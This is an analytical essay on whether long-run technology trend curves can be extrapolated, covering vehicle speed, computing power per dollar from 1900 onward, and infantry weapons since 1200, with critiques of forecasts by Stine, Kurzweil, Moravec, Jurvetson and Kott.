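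The rocket equation shows why improving the rocket could not have made Stine's forecast come true. Good chemical rockets have an exhaust speed of about 4.5 km/s. To reach just 1 percent of the speed of light, such a rocket would have to weigh about 10^289 times as much fueled as empty. For comparison, the observable universe contains something like 10^80 atoms. American engineers began testing reactors for nuclear rockets in 1959. These rockets were expected to have roughly twice the exhaust speed, which would reduce the ratio only to about 10^145. The US government canceled the program in 1973.

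Relativity rules out infinite speed for any vehicle, since nothing material can reach the speed of light. A more charitable reading of Stine measures the trip by the crew's own clocks, which run slow at high speed. At 99.99 percent of the speed of light, a crew would cover 100 light-years in about 17 months by those clocks, and going still closer to the speed of light could make the trip as short as they liked. In that sense a "near-infinite" speed is physically possible, but the energy required is a problem.

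*STINE* (Broderick, 1997), a mailing-list post with a passage from the book *The Spike*, puts the energy needed to bring a 100-ton ship to that speed at more than 220 million megatons of explosive. The standard formula gives about 150 million, which is still impractically large. Another of Stine's curves would have supplied the energy, since it implied that by 1981 one person would control as much as the Sun generates. But that forecast assumed the same ever-steeper growth, so it didn't independently support the speed forecast. Stine's other curves implied that everyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents, and that the Earth would run out of room for people early in that century.

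People at the time could believe in accelerating progress without accepting its most extreme consequences. According to the online magazine Black Gate, the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein drew a similar steepening curve of human achievement in 1952, but listed faster-than-light travel among the things not to expect soon, if ever.

People have continued to extend the speed trend. *Plateau of Progress*, a post on the technology writer Kevin Kelly's blog The Technium, discusses a chart by George Whitesides, then head of the spaceflight company Virgin Galactic, in which top speed rises steadily for a couple of centuries and then levels off. The chart's top speed, 14,000 mph, is too low for orbit. Whitesides noted that if tenfold increases resumed, vehicles could reach the speed of light by 2060. Kelly bet against it, because technologies that depend on energy have generally improved much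 more slowly than those that process information.

### Did the curve imply a breakthrough?

Stine admitted to having no idea how anyone would reach near-infinite speed, but reasoned that if the curve was right, a major scientific breakthrough had to come within 20 years, and probably within the next few, to leave time for the engineering.

This argument uses the conclusion to support the premise. The curve could continue only if somebody found a new way to travel, so its continuation couldn't be more likely than that discovery. Someone who thought a new space drive had one chance in a thousand of being found by 1982 had to give the curve at most the same chance of continuing. For the same reason, the lack of any candidate in 1961 was evidence that the curve would not continue.

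Stine's best defense is that the curve's history should raise that one-in-a-thousand chance. Inventors had come up with something faster several times before, often while experts said it couldn't happen. That is real evidence, but in the earlier transitions the successor was already working, in some crude form, while the older device was still improving. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, two years before the train record on Stine's list, and the V-2 was flying three years before a pilot broke the sound barrier. This transition had no such successor. The earlier ones therefore give a reason to bet on a clumsy new machine with room to improve, but much less reason to expect a machine based on unknown physics, and to expect it on schedule.

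Broderick called Stine's trend curves "totally bogus", meaningless lines joining four or five separate histories. Nobody concludes from runners' record-breaking that one of them will eventually run a mile in a tenth of a second. Broderick is right about 1982, but joining separate histories can't be the whole mistake, since the 1953 forecast did that too. Unlike in 1953, the next part of the curve didn't correspond to any machine that engineers knew how to build.

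Broderick didn't reject the idea of accelerating technology altogether, and thought some of Stine's projections might come true 50 or 100 years late. Broderick (1996) told the same mailing list that when Stine was asked about the old forecasts, he replied only that science fiction was still too conservative.

### Henry Adams's earlier curve

The American historian Henry Adams had made a similar forecast half a century before Stine. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how Adams generalized from the doubling of coal extraction to a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904. He later extended the law to human thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

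That result requires each doubling to take less time than the one before, as on a hyperbola. Coal output that doubles at regular intervals provides no evidence for that pattern.

Adams got the acceleration from a rule that each phase of history lasts the square root of the previous phase's length in years. A mechanical phase of 300 years from 1600 would lead to an electrical phase of about 17 years and a final one of about 4, ending in 1921. Adams also considered a mechanical phase of 400 years, which would move the end to about 2025. The choice of when one phase ended thus moved the forecast by a century. The rule also depends on the unit of time. If the phases are measured in months, 300 years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so the electrical phase would last only five years.

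### The case for envelope forecasting

Later forecasters turned this kind of reasoning into a standard method. Hetman gives its assumptions in *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, a 1977 survey for a NATO advisory group: the pace of development has a kind of inertia that carries it through successive stages, and new systems continuously take over before the old ones have exhausted their possibilities. The method's main attraction is that it avoids predicting a plateau just because one technology is reaching its limit. Hetman still expected the envelope to bend into an S-curve in the long run.

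Hetman's examples include an envelope for speed that goes from trains and aircraft through chemical rockets to nuclear rockets and interstellar spacecraft. Another chart in the same survey covers only US combat aircraft, and one of its forecasts levels off toward a "natural limit" at orbital velocity. Whether a forecast shows a ceiling on speed therefore depends on which vehicles the analyst includes. Some forecasters thought, as Stine had, that envelopes could even reveal coming breakthroughs. Hetman doubted that the method was progressing, noting that writers on the subject had been repeating the same examples for a decade.

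Robert Ayres, the source of the tire-cord and gasoline figures, was one of the method's defenders. In *Turning point*, Ayres (2006) applies the main argument for the method to the whole economy, which he says has a lot of inertia, so past trends are more likely to continue than not. This holds only while whatever drove the trend is still at work. Ayres had come to doubt that this was true of economic growth, because several of its drivers, such as job specialization and the movement of unpaid work into the paid economy, were largely used up in rich countries.

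Inertia can also prolong a slowdown. Ayres found that improvements in the efficiency of energy conversion had slowed, and expected them to slow further unless there was a huge scientific breakthrough or a radical change in policy. Stine had assumed that the breakthrough his trend needed would come. Ayres's approach is safer, but its forecasts depend heavily on when they are made. In 1961 it would have suggested further acceleration in crewed speed, and in 1982 it would have correctly suggested that the plateau would continue.

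## Computing per dollar since 1900

The best-known composite trend is the amount of computing that a dollar buys, which comes from the information-processing technologies that Kelly contrasted with vehicles. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, charted it in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (1998), using 150 machines from 1900 to 1997. His chart plots how many millions of instructions per second (MIPS) $1,000 worth of computer could carry out, and the points bend upward even though the vertical axis is logarithmic.

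An adding machine doesn't run instructions, so Moravec needed a scale that could cover both it and a personal computer. The Yale economist William Nordhaus describes the solution in *The Progress of Computing* (2002). Computing power is proportional to

(6 + log₂M + w) / ((7a + m)/8),

where M is the size of the machine's memory, w is the length in bits of the numbers it handles, and a and m are the times it takes to add and to multiply. The lower half is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for each multiplication. Memory enters only through its logarithm, so the measure mostly reflects the speed of arithmetic.

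Moravec credited mechanical and electromechanical calculators with a thousandfold gain over hand methods between 1900 and 1940, and electronic machines with a millionfold gain between 1940 and 1980. That means a doubling about every four years before 1940 and every two years afterward. *Power and Presence* (1998), an excerpt from the same book, puts the doubling time at 18 months in the 1980s and one year by the late 1990s.

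*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) has a similar chart of 49 "famous" calculators and computers, using constant dollars. The chart covers five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays (switches that a magnet opens and closes), vacuum tubes, transistors, and integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip. Moore's law applies only to integrated circuits. It is the observation by Intel co-founder Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two. Kurzweil found that computing per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001.

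The curve that Kurzweil fitted to the twentieth-century data is

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((y − 1900)/100) − 11),

where y is the year. This is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The doubling time is 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000. Whether the trend is a double exponential or an ordinary one matters enormously for forecasts. An ordinary exponential with the same slope in 2000 would be lower by a factor of about 54,000 in 2050.

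### Why one technology should follow another

Kurzweil calls each technology a paradigm. In *Kurzweil's Law* (2004), he argues that each paradigm follows an S-curve, and that as it matures, people put research money into the next one. The new paradigm usually has a niche by the time the old one nears its limit. In the 1950s, for example, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they couldn't make them any smaller without losing the vacuum. By then transistors had a strong market in portable radios. At an *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), Kurzweil said that at least twenty paradigms were waiting to replace the flat chip. He added that people can't always predict which one will win, but that "invariably" one of them is suited to continuing the growth.

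A better technology can arrive before the old one is exhausted, as the vacuum tube did. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007) dates the relay computers in its data to 1939–1944 and the vacuum-tube computers to 1942–1961, so tubes arrived three years after the first relay machine, when relay computing had hardly begun. Engineers switched because tubes were much faster, not because relays had reached their limits. A better technology could therefore also arrive long after the old one is exhausted.

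Kurzweil also gives a mathematical model for the acceleration. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Power is proportional to knowledge, and people gain knowledge at a rate proportional to the computing power they have:

V = c₁W, dW/dt = c₂V.

Together these give ordinary exponential growth, the a = 1 case of the equation dP/dt = k × P^a. To get a double exponential, Kurzweil adds spending on computers, N, which itself grows exponentially:

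dW/dt = c₂NV.

The growth rate of V is now c₁c₂N, so it rises in proportion to spending. (The final formula in Kurzweil's essay has time squared in the exponent, which isn't a double exponential. The equations do lead to one if solved correctly.)

The model fits poorly with how much spending rose. Nordhaus estimates that computers, software and office equipment grew from 0.1 percent of the total capital stock in 1945 to 2.3 percent in 2000, while the capital stock itself was growing. If spending rose even 23-fold, the growth rate should have done the same, but on Kurzweil's own fitted curve it only doubled. Extra spending must have accelerated progress much less than the model assumes, as it did for the gasoline refiners whose costs kept rising.

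### Nordhaus's series

Nordhaus began studying the question after seeing Moravec's data. He found little documentation and some errors, so he began checking the figures against original sources. The 2007 version of his study covers 253 devices. Its cost figures include running costs and an annual charge for capital, with 10 percent interest, 10 percent depreciation and 2,000 hours of use a year.

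The clearest result is a sharp break during the Second World War. Computing productivity grew by about 3 percent a year before the 1940s and by an average of 45 percent a year from 1945. These are logarithmic rates, so 45 percent means doubling about every 18 months. A statistical test for a change in slope gave 1944 as the most likely year of the break, though the data can't distinguish it from the years on either side.

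The three series agree well after the war and very badly before it:

| Period | Moravec's doubling time | Kurzweil's doubling time | Nordhaus's doubling time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the war | 4 years | 3 years (1910–1950) | about 23 years |
| 1945 to 1980 | 2 years | 2 years (1950–1966) | 1.9 years |
| After 1980 | 18 months, then 1 year | 1 year (around 2001) | 1.1 years |

Moravec estimates a thousandfold improvement by 1940, while Nordhaus estimates perhaps tenfold. A 1946 contest in Tokyo suggests that Nordhaus is closer. The US Army's most expert electric calculator operator in Japan competed against a champion abacus user from the Japanese postal ministry. On the addition problems, the abacus user averaged 75 seconds and the calculator operator 120. Nordhaus thinks an average abacus user would have done much worse, but even a champion should not have beaten a machine a thousand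 times faster than hand calculation.

Nordhaus's early data are weak too. He and a research assistant found performance data for 32 technologies from before 1940, but considered only 12 reasonably reliable on both price and performance. Estimates for the same machine differ by as much as a factor of three. Errors of that size could change the prewar growth rate a good deal, but they could not hide the break. Over 40 years, growth of 3 percent a year multiplies performance by about 3.3, while growth of 45 percent a year multiplies it by about 66 million.

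The break offers a simpler explanation of the curve that Moravec and Kurzweil saw. A shallow line followed by a steep one looks like a smooth upward bend, especially if the analyst averages across the break. Kurzweil's three-year doubling time does this because it covers 1910 to 1950. It implies a gain of about 10,000-fold over those 40 years, whereas Nordhaus's average rates before and after 1945 imply less than 30-fold.

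After the war the growth rate didn't rise steadily either. Progress was fastest in 1945–1955 and 1985–1995, and slowed to 22 percent a year in the 1970s, for reasons Nordhaus couldn't determine. The break dates also depend on the analysis. In his 2002 draft, which used 187 devices, Nordhaus found accelerations at 1940 and 1980 and a slowdown at 1960. In the 2007 version, he put the accelerations at 1945 and 1985. Only the change in the 1940s is large enough to show up under any reasonable choice of analysis.

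On a logarithmic scale, more than half of the postwar improvement came after 1980. At Nordhaus's rates, the cost of a computation fell about 400,000-fold from 1945 to 1980 and about 17 million-fold from 1980 to 2006. Nearly all of the second fall came from microprocessors with, in Nordhaus's words, a "largely unchanged core architecture". The steepest long stretch of the composite trend is therefore evidence of how far a single technology can improve, and it contains no transition between Kurzweil's paradigms.

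### Measures, prices and missing machines

A computation in 1900 may not be the same thing as one in 2000. Nordhaus measured early machines by how fast they added, and recent ones with benchmark suites that include problems in quantum physics. Linking several measures end to end could let errors build up. To check, Nordhaus had a personal computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. It was 470 billion times as powerful as hand calculation by Moravec's formula and 410 billion times by the linked index. The two figures are close, but the check only tests arithmetic.

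For other work, the benchmark matters more. Between 1992 and 2002, performance per dollar grew by 62 percent a year on Nordhaus's index and by 52 percent on a benchmark for ordinary personal-computer tasks. Over 40 years, that difference would compound to a factor of about 55. The choice of price adjustment also matters. By 2006, computing was about 7 trillion times cheaper than hand calculation after adjusting for general inflation, but about 73 trillion times cheaper relative to wages.

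Another problem is that Moravec and Kurzweil divided a machine's performance by its price, which leaves out the clerk's time. That time was the main cost of calculation in the early part of the charts. A clerk could also add with a pencil, which cost almost nothing, so by their measure the pencil should rank above every adding machine of 1909, even though a test by the manufacturer Burroughs found that its machine made a clerk six times as fast. The omission hardly matters for a modern computer doing billions of operations unattended, but it makes the prewar slope of a price-only chart hard to interpret.

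Some early machines are also hard to rate. Kurzweil's chart goes back to the electromechanical machines of the 1890 US census. According to Nordhaus, the census tabulator could count the people in each category but couldn't subtract, multiply or divide. For early machines that couldn't multiply, he assumed the operator would add repeatedly, and ratings that rest on such assumptions could be badly wrong.

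One badly rated early machine hardly changes the growth rate fitted to the whole century. If 49 points lie at equal intervals over 100 years and the first is wrong by a factor of 100, the fitted rate changes by less than 2 percent. The same error near the middle of the period changes it even less. But if ten of the points cover 1900 to 1940, with a true doubling time of three years, the same error in the first point changes the fitted prewar rate by about a quarter. Errors in the early points therefore do little to weaken the claim that computing became vastly cheaper over the century, but they cast more doubt on the claim that its price was already falling at a steady exponential rate before electronics.

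Kurzweil's rule is to plot only the most cost-effective machines of each period. This makes sense for an envelope, since a buyer who wants cheap computing can ignore the worse machines. The rule is harder to apply, because a famous machine may not have been good value. Nordhaus calculated that an IBM supercomputer listed in 2002 cost about 34 times as much per unit of performance as a Dell personal computer of 2004. Kurzweil also included a British wartime codebreaking machine that nobody could buy.

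The rule also makes the result depend on how many machines were available. Suppose that machines of the same year typically differ from the average by a factor of three (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). The best of 1,000 models will then beat the best of 10 by a factor of about 6.5, even if the average is the same. That difference is trivial compared with a trillionfold gain, but not compared with the tenfold gain that Nordhaus found before the war. In the other direction, Moravec and Nordhaus both noticed that machines had become more alike in value by the 1990s, which brings the best closer to the average and makes the envelope rise more slowly.

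The chart can never show a failed successor. If engineers had spent 20 years on a new kind of computer that never beat the old kind, the new kind would not appear on the chart. The envelope might be flat during those years, but it couldn't fall, and every technology on the chart would still have advanced the trend.

### Newer chips on the old chart

The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson has kept extending Kurzweil's chart. In his *Moore's Law over 120 Years* (2016), the newest seven points are all Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs), which follow 30 years of general-purpose processors. A GPU does many simple calculations at once, which suits neural networks. *122 Years of Moore's Law Tesla AI Update* (2021) added chips designed specifically for neural networks, including Tesla's D1. In *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023), Jurvetson added Nvidia's A100 and H100, and described the H100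 as partway between a GPU and a specialized chip because of its performance on 8-bit numbers.

Jurvetson defends these changes by arguing that customers want computation, not transistors, and that neural networks account for most new computing. That may justify the new points as a guide to the cost of running neural networks, but it doesn't make them comparable with the old ones. Moravec estimated that a general-purpose machine may need ten times the resources of one specialized for a task, and the difference can be much larger. He rated the chess chips in Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, as equivalent to 3 million MIPS, but the computer's general-purpose part at only 1,000 MIPS.

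Using shorter numbers also increases computing per dollar. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers by the schoolbook method takes 32 × 32 = 1,024 one-bit products, while multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes 64. Switching from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers can therefore give up to 16 times as many multiplications from similar hardware. If computing per dollar doubles every year, the full 16-fold gain equals four years of progress, but a designer can make this switch only once.

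Kurzweil had already made a similar change in 2001. His forecast from 2000 onward assumes the simpler calculations of a neural network, which he put at no more than a hundredth of the cost of conventional ones. He estimated that this was equivalent to about six years of progress. The change may be reasonable for someone interested in imitating brains, but it starts exactly where the data end, so the historical trend can't be used to test it.

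Some of Jurvetson's points are also estimates. Google didn't publish enough about its neural-network chips, so in 2021 he assumed a performance figure, and later learned that he had slightly overestimated their performance per dollar. The top right point in *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024) is a prediction for 2026, for an analog chip from Mythic, a company Jurvetson had invested in. He labels it as a prediction, but it extends the line on the chart as a real machine would.

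The 2016 chart also had a drafting error. A reader noticed that a machine Kurzweil had dated to 2008 appeared at about 2004. Jurvetson checked the data, found nothing wrong, and eventually realized that he had distorted the points while enlarging a slide. He then replaced the chart. Later versions also show the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed, at about 1898. Nordhaus notes that nobody built it during Babbage's lifetime. Jurvetson defended its position by dating its construction to 1890–1910.

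Jurvetson also claims that the Great Depression and the world wars did not meaningfully change the long-term path. That may be true of the Depression, but the one large break Nordhaus finds comes in the middle of a world war.

### Lanier's law of decline

In *Postscript Re*, an essay for the online magazine Edge, the computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier (2000) asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fit. He showed how a pessimist could do the same with spaceflight by starting with Sputnik, continuing through Apollo and the space shuttle, and finishing with the Mars missions that had recently failed. The result is a law of decline, by which space exploration must eventually wind down. Lanier had heard opponents of NASA's budget argue this way. He didn't believe the argument, but thought it essentially similar to Kurzweil's.

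Lanier's other example was the growth of dinosaurs. Someone extrapolating that trend might have predicted dinosaurs tall enough to touch the Moon. Kurzweil replied in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that size may or may not help an animal, whereas better price-performance clearly gives a technology an advantage.

That is a fair answer about dinosaurs, but it only explains why people would want cheaper computing. A clear advantage for whoever succeeds doesn't ensure that anyone will. People wanted better gasoline too. In spaceflight, price-performance can be measured by the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit, and the shuttle was worse by that measure than the earlier Saturn V rocket, which launched the Apollo missions.

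Kurzweil could give a stronger answer. Lanier's spaceflight curve joins events with no common unit, so a pessimist can decide how impressive each one was, whereas other people can check computations per dollar. Nordhaus did, with five times as many devices as Kurzweil and no commitment to a smooth curve, and found the same enormous improvement after 1945, so Kurzweil's choice of points can't have produced it. That choice could more easily have produced the smoothness of the trend across all five technologies, and Nordhaus's data don't show that smoothness.

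### Four transitions

Five technologies give four transitions, and these, not the dozens of machines on the chart, are the evidence about the next one. (Jurvetson writes of "five paradigm shifts", but Kurzweil's claim is that a new paradigm has taken over at least four times.)

How much do four successes show? Let p be the chance that a technology gets a successor that continues the improvement. Suppose that, before looking at the record, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. The probability of four successes in a row is p⁴, so after seeing them the probability density of p is 5p⁴. The chance that the next transition succeeds is

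∫₀¹ p × 5p⁴ dp = 5/6,

and the chance that the next three all succeed is

∫₀¹ p³ × 5p⁴ dp = 5/8.

After n successes and no failures, the chance that the next m transitions all succeed is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). If someone mistook a hundred data points for a hundred successful transitions, the formula would give a 99 percent chance that the next transition succeeds and a 97 percent chance that the next three all do.

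The number four is debatable. Nordhaus lists seven stages of computation, starting with hand calculation and mechanical devices, which makes six transitions, though the early ones brought little improvement. There are also reasons to count fewer than four. Relays and vacuum tubes entered computing within about three years of each other, around the start of the Second World War. If the same burst of demand and money brought both, they are closer to one success than two. And an integrated circuit consists of transistors, so the move to integrated circuits changed the manufacturing more than the physical mechanism.

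| Treatment of the record | Next transition succeeds | Next three all succeed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Six transitions, from Nordhaus's seven stages | 88% | 70% |
| Four transitions, from Kurzweil's five technologies | 83% | 63% |
| Three, with relays and tubes merged | 80% | 57% |
| Two, with transistors and integrated circuits also merged | 75% | 50% |
| No weight on the record, because of selection | 50% | 25% |

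The last row allows for survivorship bias, which affects computing as it does tire cord. Its effect depends on how p varies between technological series. If each series has its own p, and these are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then 5/6 is still correct for a survivor, because series with a high p survive more often. But if all series share one unknown p, and there are enough of them that some would survive four transitions anyway, then finding a survivor gives no information about p, and the chances go back to 1/2 and 1/4.

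The truth is probably somewhere between these. Suppose one series in ten has p = 0.9 and the rest have p = 0.5. Of the series that get through four transitions, about 54 percent have p = 0.9. A series that has got through four then has a 72 percent chance of getting through the next one and a 45 percent chance of getting through all of the next three. To improve on this guess, a forecaster would have to count the series that failed, which charts of computing leave out.

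Dependence between future transitions can raise the chance of a long run. If all three transitions depend on the same research budgets and demand, they may succeed or fail together. If they always did, the chance that all three succeed would equal the chance that one does, which is 5/6 instead of 5/8. Better computers may also make it easier to design whatever comes next. But if each successor is harder to find than the last, p falls with every transition, and even 5/6 is too high.

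None of these probabilities covers the pace of improvement. Someone in 1940 could have correctly predicted that a new technology would replace the mechanical calculator. But if they had extended the prewar growth rate, they would have expected computing to become about three times cheaper between 1945 and 1980, whereas it became about 400,000 times cheaper.

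## Small arms since 1200

Infantry weapons have no agreed measure of progress, whereas people who charted computing broadly agreed that cheaper calculation was progress, even though they argued about which machines to plot. Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019) therefore built a measure in *Discovering a Regularity*, choosing it so that it would rise along a regular curve. The researchers, then at the US Army Research Laboratory, report that the curve spans 800 years, and they know of no exponential or faster-than-exponential trend in any technology that has lasted longer.

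The data cover more than 120 weapons that one foot soldier could use as a main weapon, from bows and crossbows through muskets and rifles to assault rifles. The dataset includes every weapon in its source that met these criteria, which rules out one kind of cherry-picking. It lists each weapon's projectile speed and mass, its maximum rate of fire, and the range at which a soldier has an acceptable chance of hitting a target.

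Muzzle energy, the kinetic energy of the projectile as it leaves the weapon, follows no regular trend. From their sample data, it works out at about 110 joules for a longbow, 3,350 for an eighteenth-century musket and 1,660 for a modern assault rifle. Range and rate of fire don't follow an obvious trend either. So Kott and colleagues combined the four attributes into a "Figure of Regularity",

F = k × V^α × D^β × M^γ × R^δ,

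where V is speed, D is range, M is mass, R is rate of fire and k sets the scale. The exponents determine how much each attribute counts.

These exponents don't come from tests of how useful the weapons were. The researchers first assume a shape for the growth of F over time. Then they search for the exponents and the curve together, looking for the combination that brings the weapons closest to the curve. With the shape they preferred, this gives

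F = 0.0000011 × V² × D^2.35 × M^0.61 × R^0.39

log F = 1 + 0.00000827 × (year − 1200)².

The logarithm is base 10, so each extra unit means a tenfold rise. The values below follow from these formulas and the sample data.

| Weapon | Year | Muzzle energy (joules) | log F | log F on the curve |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Longbow | 1180 | 113 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Handgonne (early hand cannon) | 1350 | 422 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
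| Harquebus (early long gun) | 1455 | 801 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Brown Bess musket | 1722 | 3,352 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Berdan rifle | 1870 | 1,891 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| M27 assault rifle | 2008 | 1,660 | 6.0 | 6.4 |

Some of these weapons differ from the curve by a factor of about three, but the curve rises 250,000-fold between the first weapon and the last.

The size of that rise depends partly on a convention. Only the ratios between the exponents affect the fit, and Kott and colleagues set the exponent on speed at 2 to match the formula for kinetic energy. If they had set it at 1 and halved the others, the fit would be just as good, but F would have risen 500-fold instead of 250,000-fold. The data therefore can't determine how fast F grows, which is usually what people want to learn from a trend.

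### Five curves and five measures

Kott and colleagues tried five curves. In the plain exponential, F grows at a constant rate. In the quadratic and cubic versions, log F rises with the square or the cube of time, so growth speeds up. The double exponential comes from Kurzweil. In the piecewise curve, F grows at one constant rate up to 1832 and at a higher constant rate afterward.

| Assumed curve | Exponent on range | Exponent on mass | Exponent on rate of fire | R² | BIC | Hindcast error |
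|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Exponential | 1.81 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.942 | −303 | 13.3% |
| Quadratic (chosen) | 2.35 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.955 | −326 | 11.2% |
| Cubic | 2.70 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.950 | −315 | 17.9% |
| Double exponential | 2.20 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.955 | −318 | 11.4% |
| Piecewise | 1.64 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.961 | −334 | 15.3% |

R² is the share of the variation that the curve accounts for. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is a score that falls as the fit gets closer and rises with each adjustable number, so lower is better. A hindcast tests a method by using it to forecast past data that the analyst left out of the fit.

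All five curves fit well, but with very different measures. Going from the musket's 3 rounds a minute to the assault rifle's 700 multiplies F by 1.1 with the exponential's exponents, by 8 with the quadratic's and by 150 with the cubic's. The assumed curve even affects whether early guns rate higher than bows. The harquebus scores six times as high as the longbow with the exponential's exponents, 2.4 times as high with the quadratic's and about 10 percent lower with the cubic's. This is probably because a cubic curve is almost flat near its starting point, so the weapons fit it best when the measure rates the early ones about equally.

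Kott and colleagues set the exponential curve aside because it implied that rate of fire counted for almost nothing, which they thought implausible given how much effort people had put into raising it. This is a sensible use of outside knowledge. But the exponential's R² was only slightly lower, so their case for faster-than-exponential growth rests partly on a judgment about what the measure ought to look like.

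Free exponents can produce a trend. For example, suppose that attribute x grows steadily by a factor of 100 over 400 years and then stops, while y doesn't change for those 400 years and then grows steadily by a factor of 10 over the next 400. Three measures of this same history give three different trends. The measure x × y grows 100-fold and then 10-fold, so progress seems to slow down. The measure x × y² grows 100-fold in each half, which is a perfect exponential. The measure x × y³ grows 100-fold and then 1,000-fold, so progress seems to accelerate.

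Among the sample weapons, projectile speed rose almost tenfold between the longbow and a musket of 1595, then barely changed until after 1870. Effective range was 75 meters for both the longbow and the Brown Bess, and has since grown about sevenfold.

Kott and colleagues fitted only a few adjustable exponents to more than 120 weapons, so they could not have produced an R² of 0.95 if the attributes had moved up and down at random. The fit shows that weapons changed consistently enough for someone to estimate a weapon's date from its four attributes. Arthur Alexander and J. R. Nelson developed the method in 1973 to make such estimates for jet engines. *Relating Technology to Acquisition Costs* (Nelson and Timson, 1974) describes the method's output as a "time of arrival", the date when engines reach a given level of performance.

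But a measure of how modern a weapon looks will rise with time whether or not any law governs progress. Kott and colleagues leave open whether F measures performance at all, and warn that raising it doesn't necessarily make a better weapon. Alexander himself later came to doubt this kind of measure. In *Measuring Technological Change of Heterogeneous Products* (1984), Alexander and Mitchell tried to build such measures for milling machines, airliners and turbine engines. They concluded that product characteristics "cannot be counted on" to give adequate measures of technological change, because lists of characteristics always leave something out.

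The difficulty is similar to that with "grue", which Goodman defined to fit every emerald examined so far. The five versions of F fit past weapons about equally well but differ on future ones. A new rifle that doubled the rate of fire and changed nothing else would raise F by 1 percent with the exponential's exponents and by 89 percent with the cubic's. Unlike "grue", F is made of ordinary physical quantities and has no date in its definition. But nobody had used F before, so it lacks the record of successful predictions that supports "green".

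An index that its makers hadn't fitted to time would give better evidence. The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization's *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964) proposed one for the US Army. Trevor Dupuy, who directed the organization, multiplied a weapon's realistic hourly rate of fire by factors for range, accuracy, reliability and the effect of a hit. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Theoretical Lethality Index is useful for military history* gives values of 19 for a seventeenth-century musket, 43 for an eighteenth-century flintlock and 495 for an American rifle of 1903. Several of the factors are subjective and open to reasonable dispute. But Dupuy didn't choose them to make the weapons fit a curve, so a fit would be a real discovery.

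### The choice of the quadratic

Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2021) acknowledge in *Anticipating the Next Technology* that the piecewise curve had the best R² and BIC. They chose the quadratic anyway because it has two adjustable parameters instead of four and had the lowest hindcast error.

BIC already includes a penalty for extra numbers, so the first reason counts the same thing twice. (The BIC scores are hard to compare in any case. BIC is meant for rival explanations of the same data, and here each curve has its own version of F.)

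The hindcast error is a better reason, but the test put the piecewise curve at a disadvantage. Two of the three hindcasts used only data from before 1800, which can't be used to estimate the growth rate after 1832. A defender of the quadratic could answer that this is fair, since a forecaster in 1800 couldn't have known about the break either. That seems right to me as a matter of forecasting practice, but a forecaster today can't foresee the next break either.

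In a separate article the same year, *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, Kott (2019) himself preferred a break to a smooth curve. The article covered a wider set of weapons, including artillery and tanks, and used a different measure, based mainly on the energy a weapon can direct at a target per unit of time and per unit of the weapon's mass. That energy doubled about every 60 years before the 1830s and about every 15 years afterward. On the quadratic curve for small arms, the doubling time of F instead shrinks gradually, from about 180 years in 1300 to 30 in 1800 and 23 in 2000. The history of computing raised the same question of whether growth accelerated smoothly or jumped once, and the better data there favored a jump.

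The wider study, Kott's *Toward universal laws of technology evolution* (2020), involved more choices and reports a single regularity that runs from bowmen to tanks. The horizontal axis of one chart, which SciTechDaily reproduces in *U.S. Army Research Uncovers Pattern in Progression of Weapons Technologies* (2019), combines the date with the weapon's mass. Lawrence (2019), in *Data Used for the ARL Paper*, quotes Kott's note on a seventeenth-century cavalryman who carried both a gun and a sword. Kott averaged the two, assigned an "artificial projectile mass and velocity", and took the rate of fire from the number of sword blows a minute. One such entry among 195 hardly affects the result, but a reader of the chart would not guess that it was there.

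### Hindcasts from 1800 and 1900

The best evidence for the small-arms trend comes from the hindcasts. Kott and colleagues fitted the exponents to data from before 1800 and forecast the periods 1800–1900 and 1800–2015. They then did the same with data from before 1900 to forecast 1900–2015. The quadratic's average error over the three tests was 11.2 percent.

The percentage almost certainly refers to log F, because many weapons differ from even the final curve by a factor of two or three, so the forecast is less accurate than it sounds. When log F is 5, an error of 11.2 percent is 0.56, so F itself is off by a factor of 3.6. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. If the curve began at 4 instead of 1, the same error would be only 7 percent. Still, a factor of 3.6 is a respectable error for the forecast from 1800 to 2015, over which the curve rises about 330-fold. It would be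 less impressive for 1800 to 1900, when the curve rises only about 12-fold.

The later weapons had no influence on the exponents, so the tests are independent in that important respect. But the researchers chose the four attributes and the five curves in 2019, already knowing how weapons had developed. An analyst in 1800, when infantry weapons fired a few shots a minute at most, might not have included rate of fire. The researchers also chose the quadratic partly for its low error. The best of five scores tends to be partly luck, and the double exponential did almost as well.

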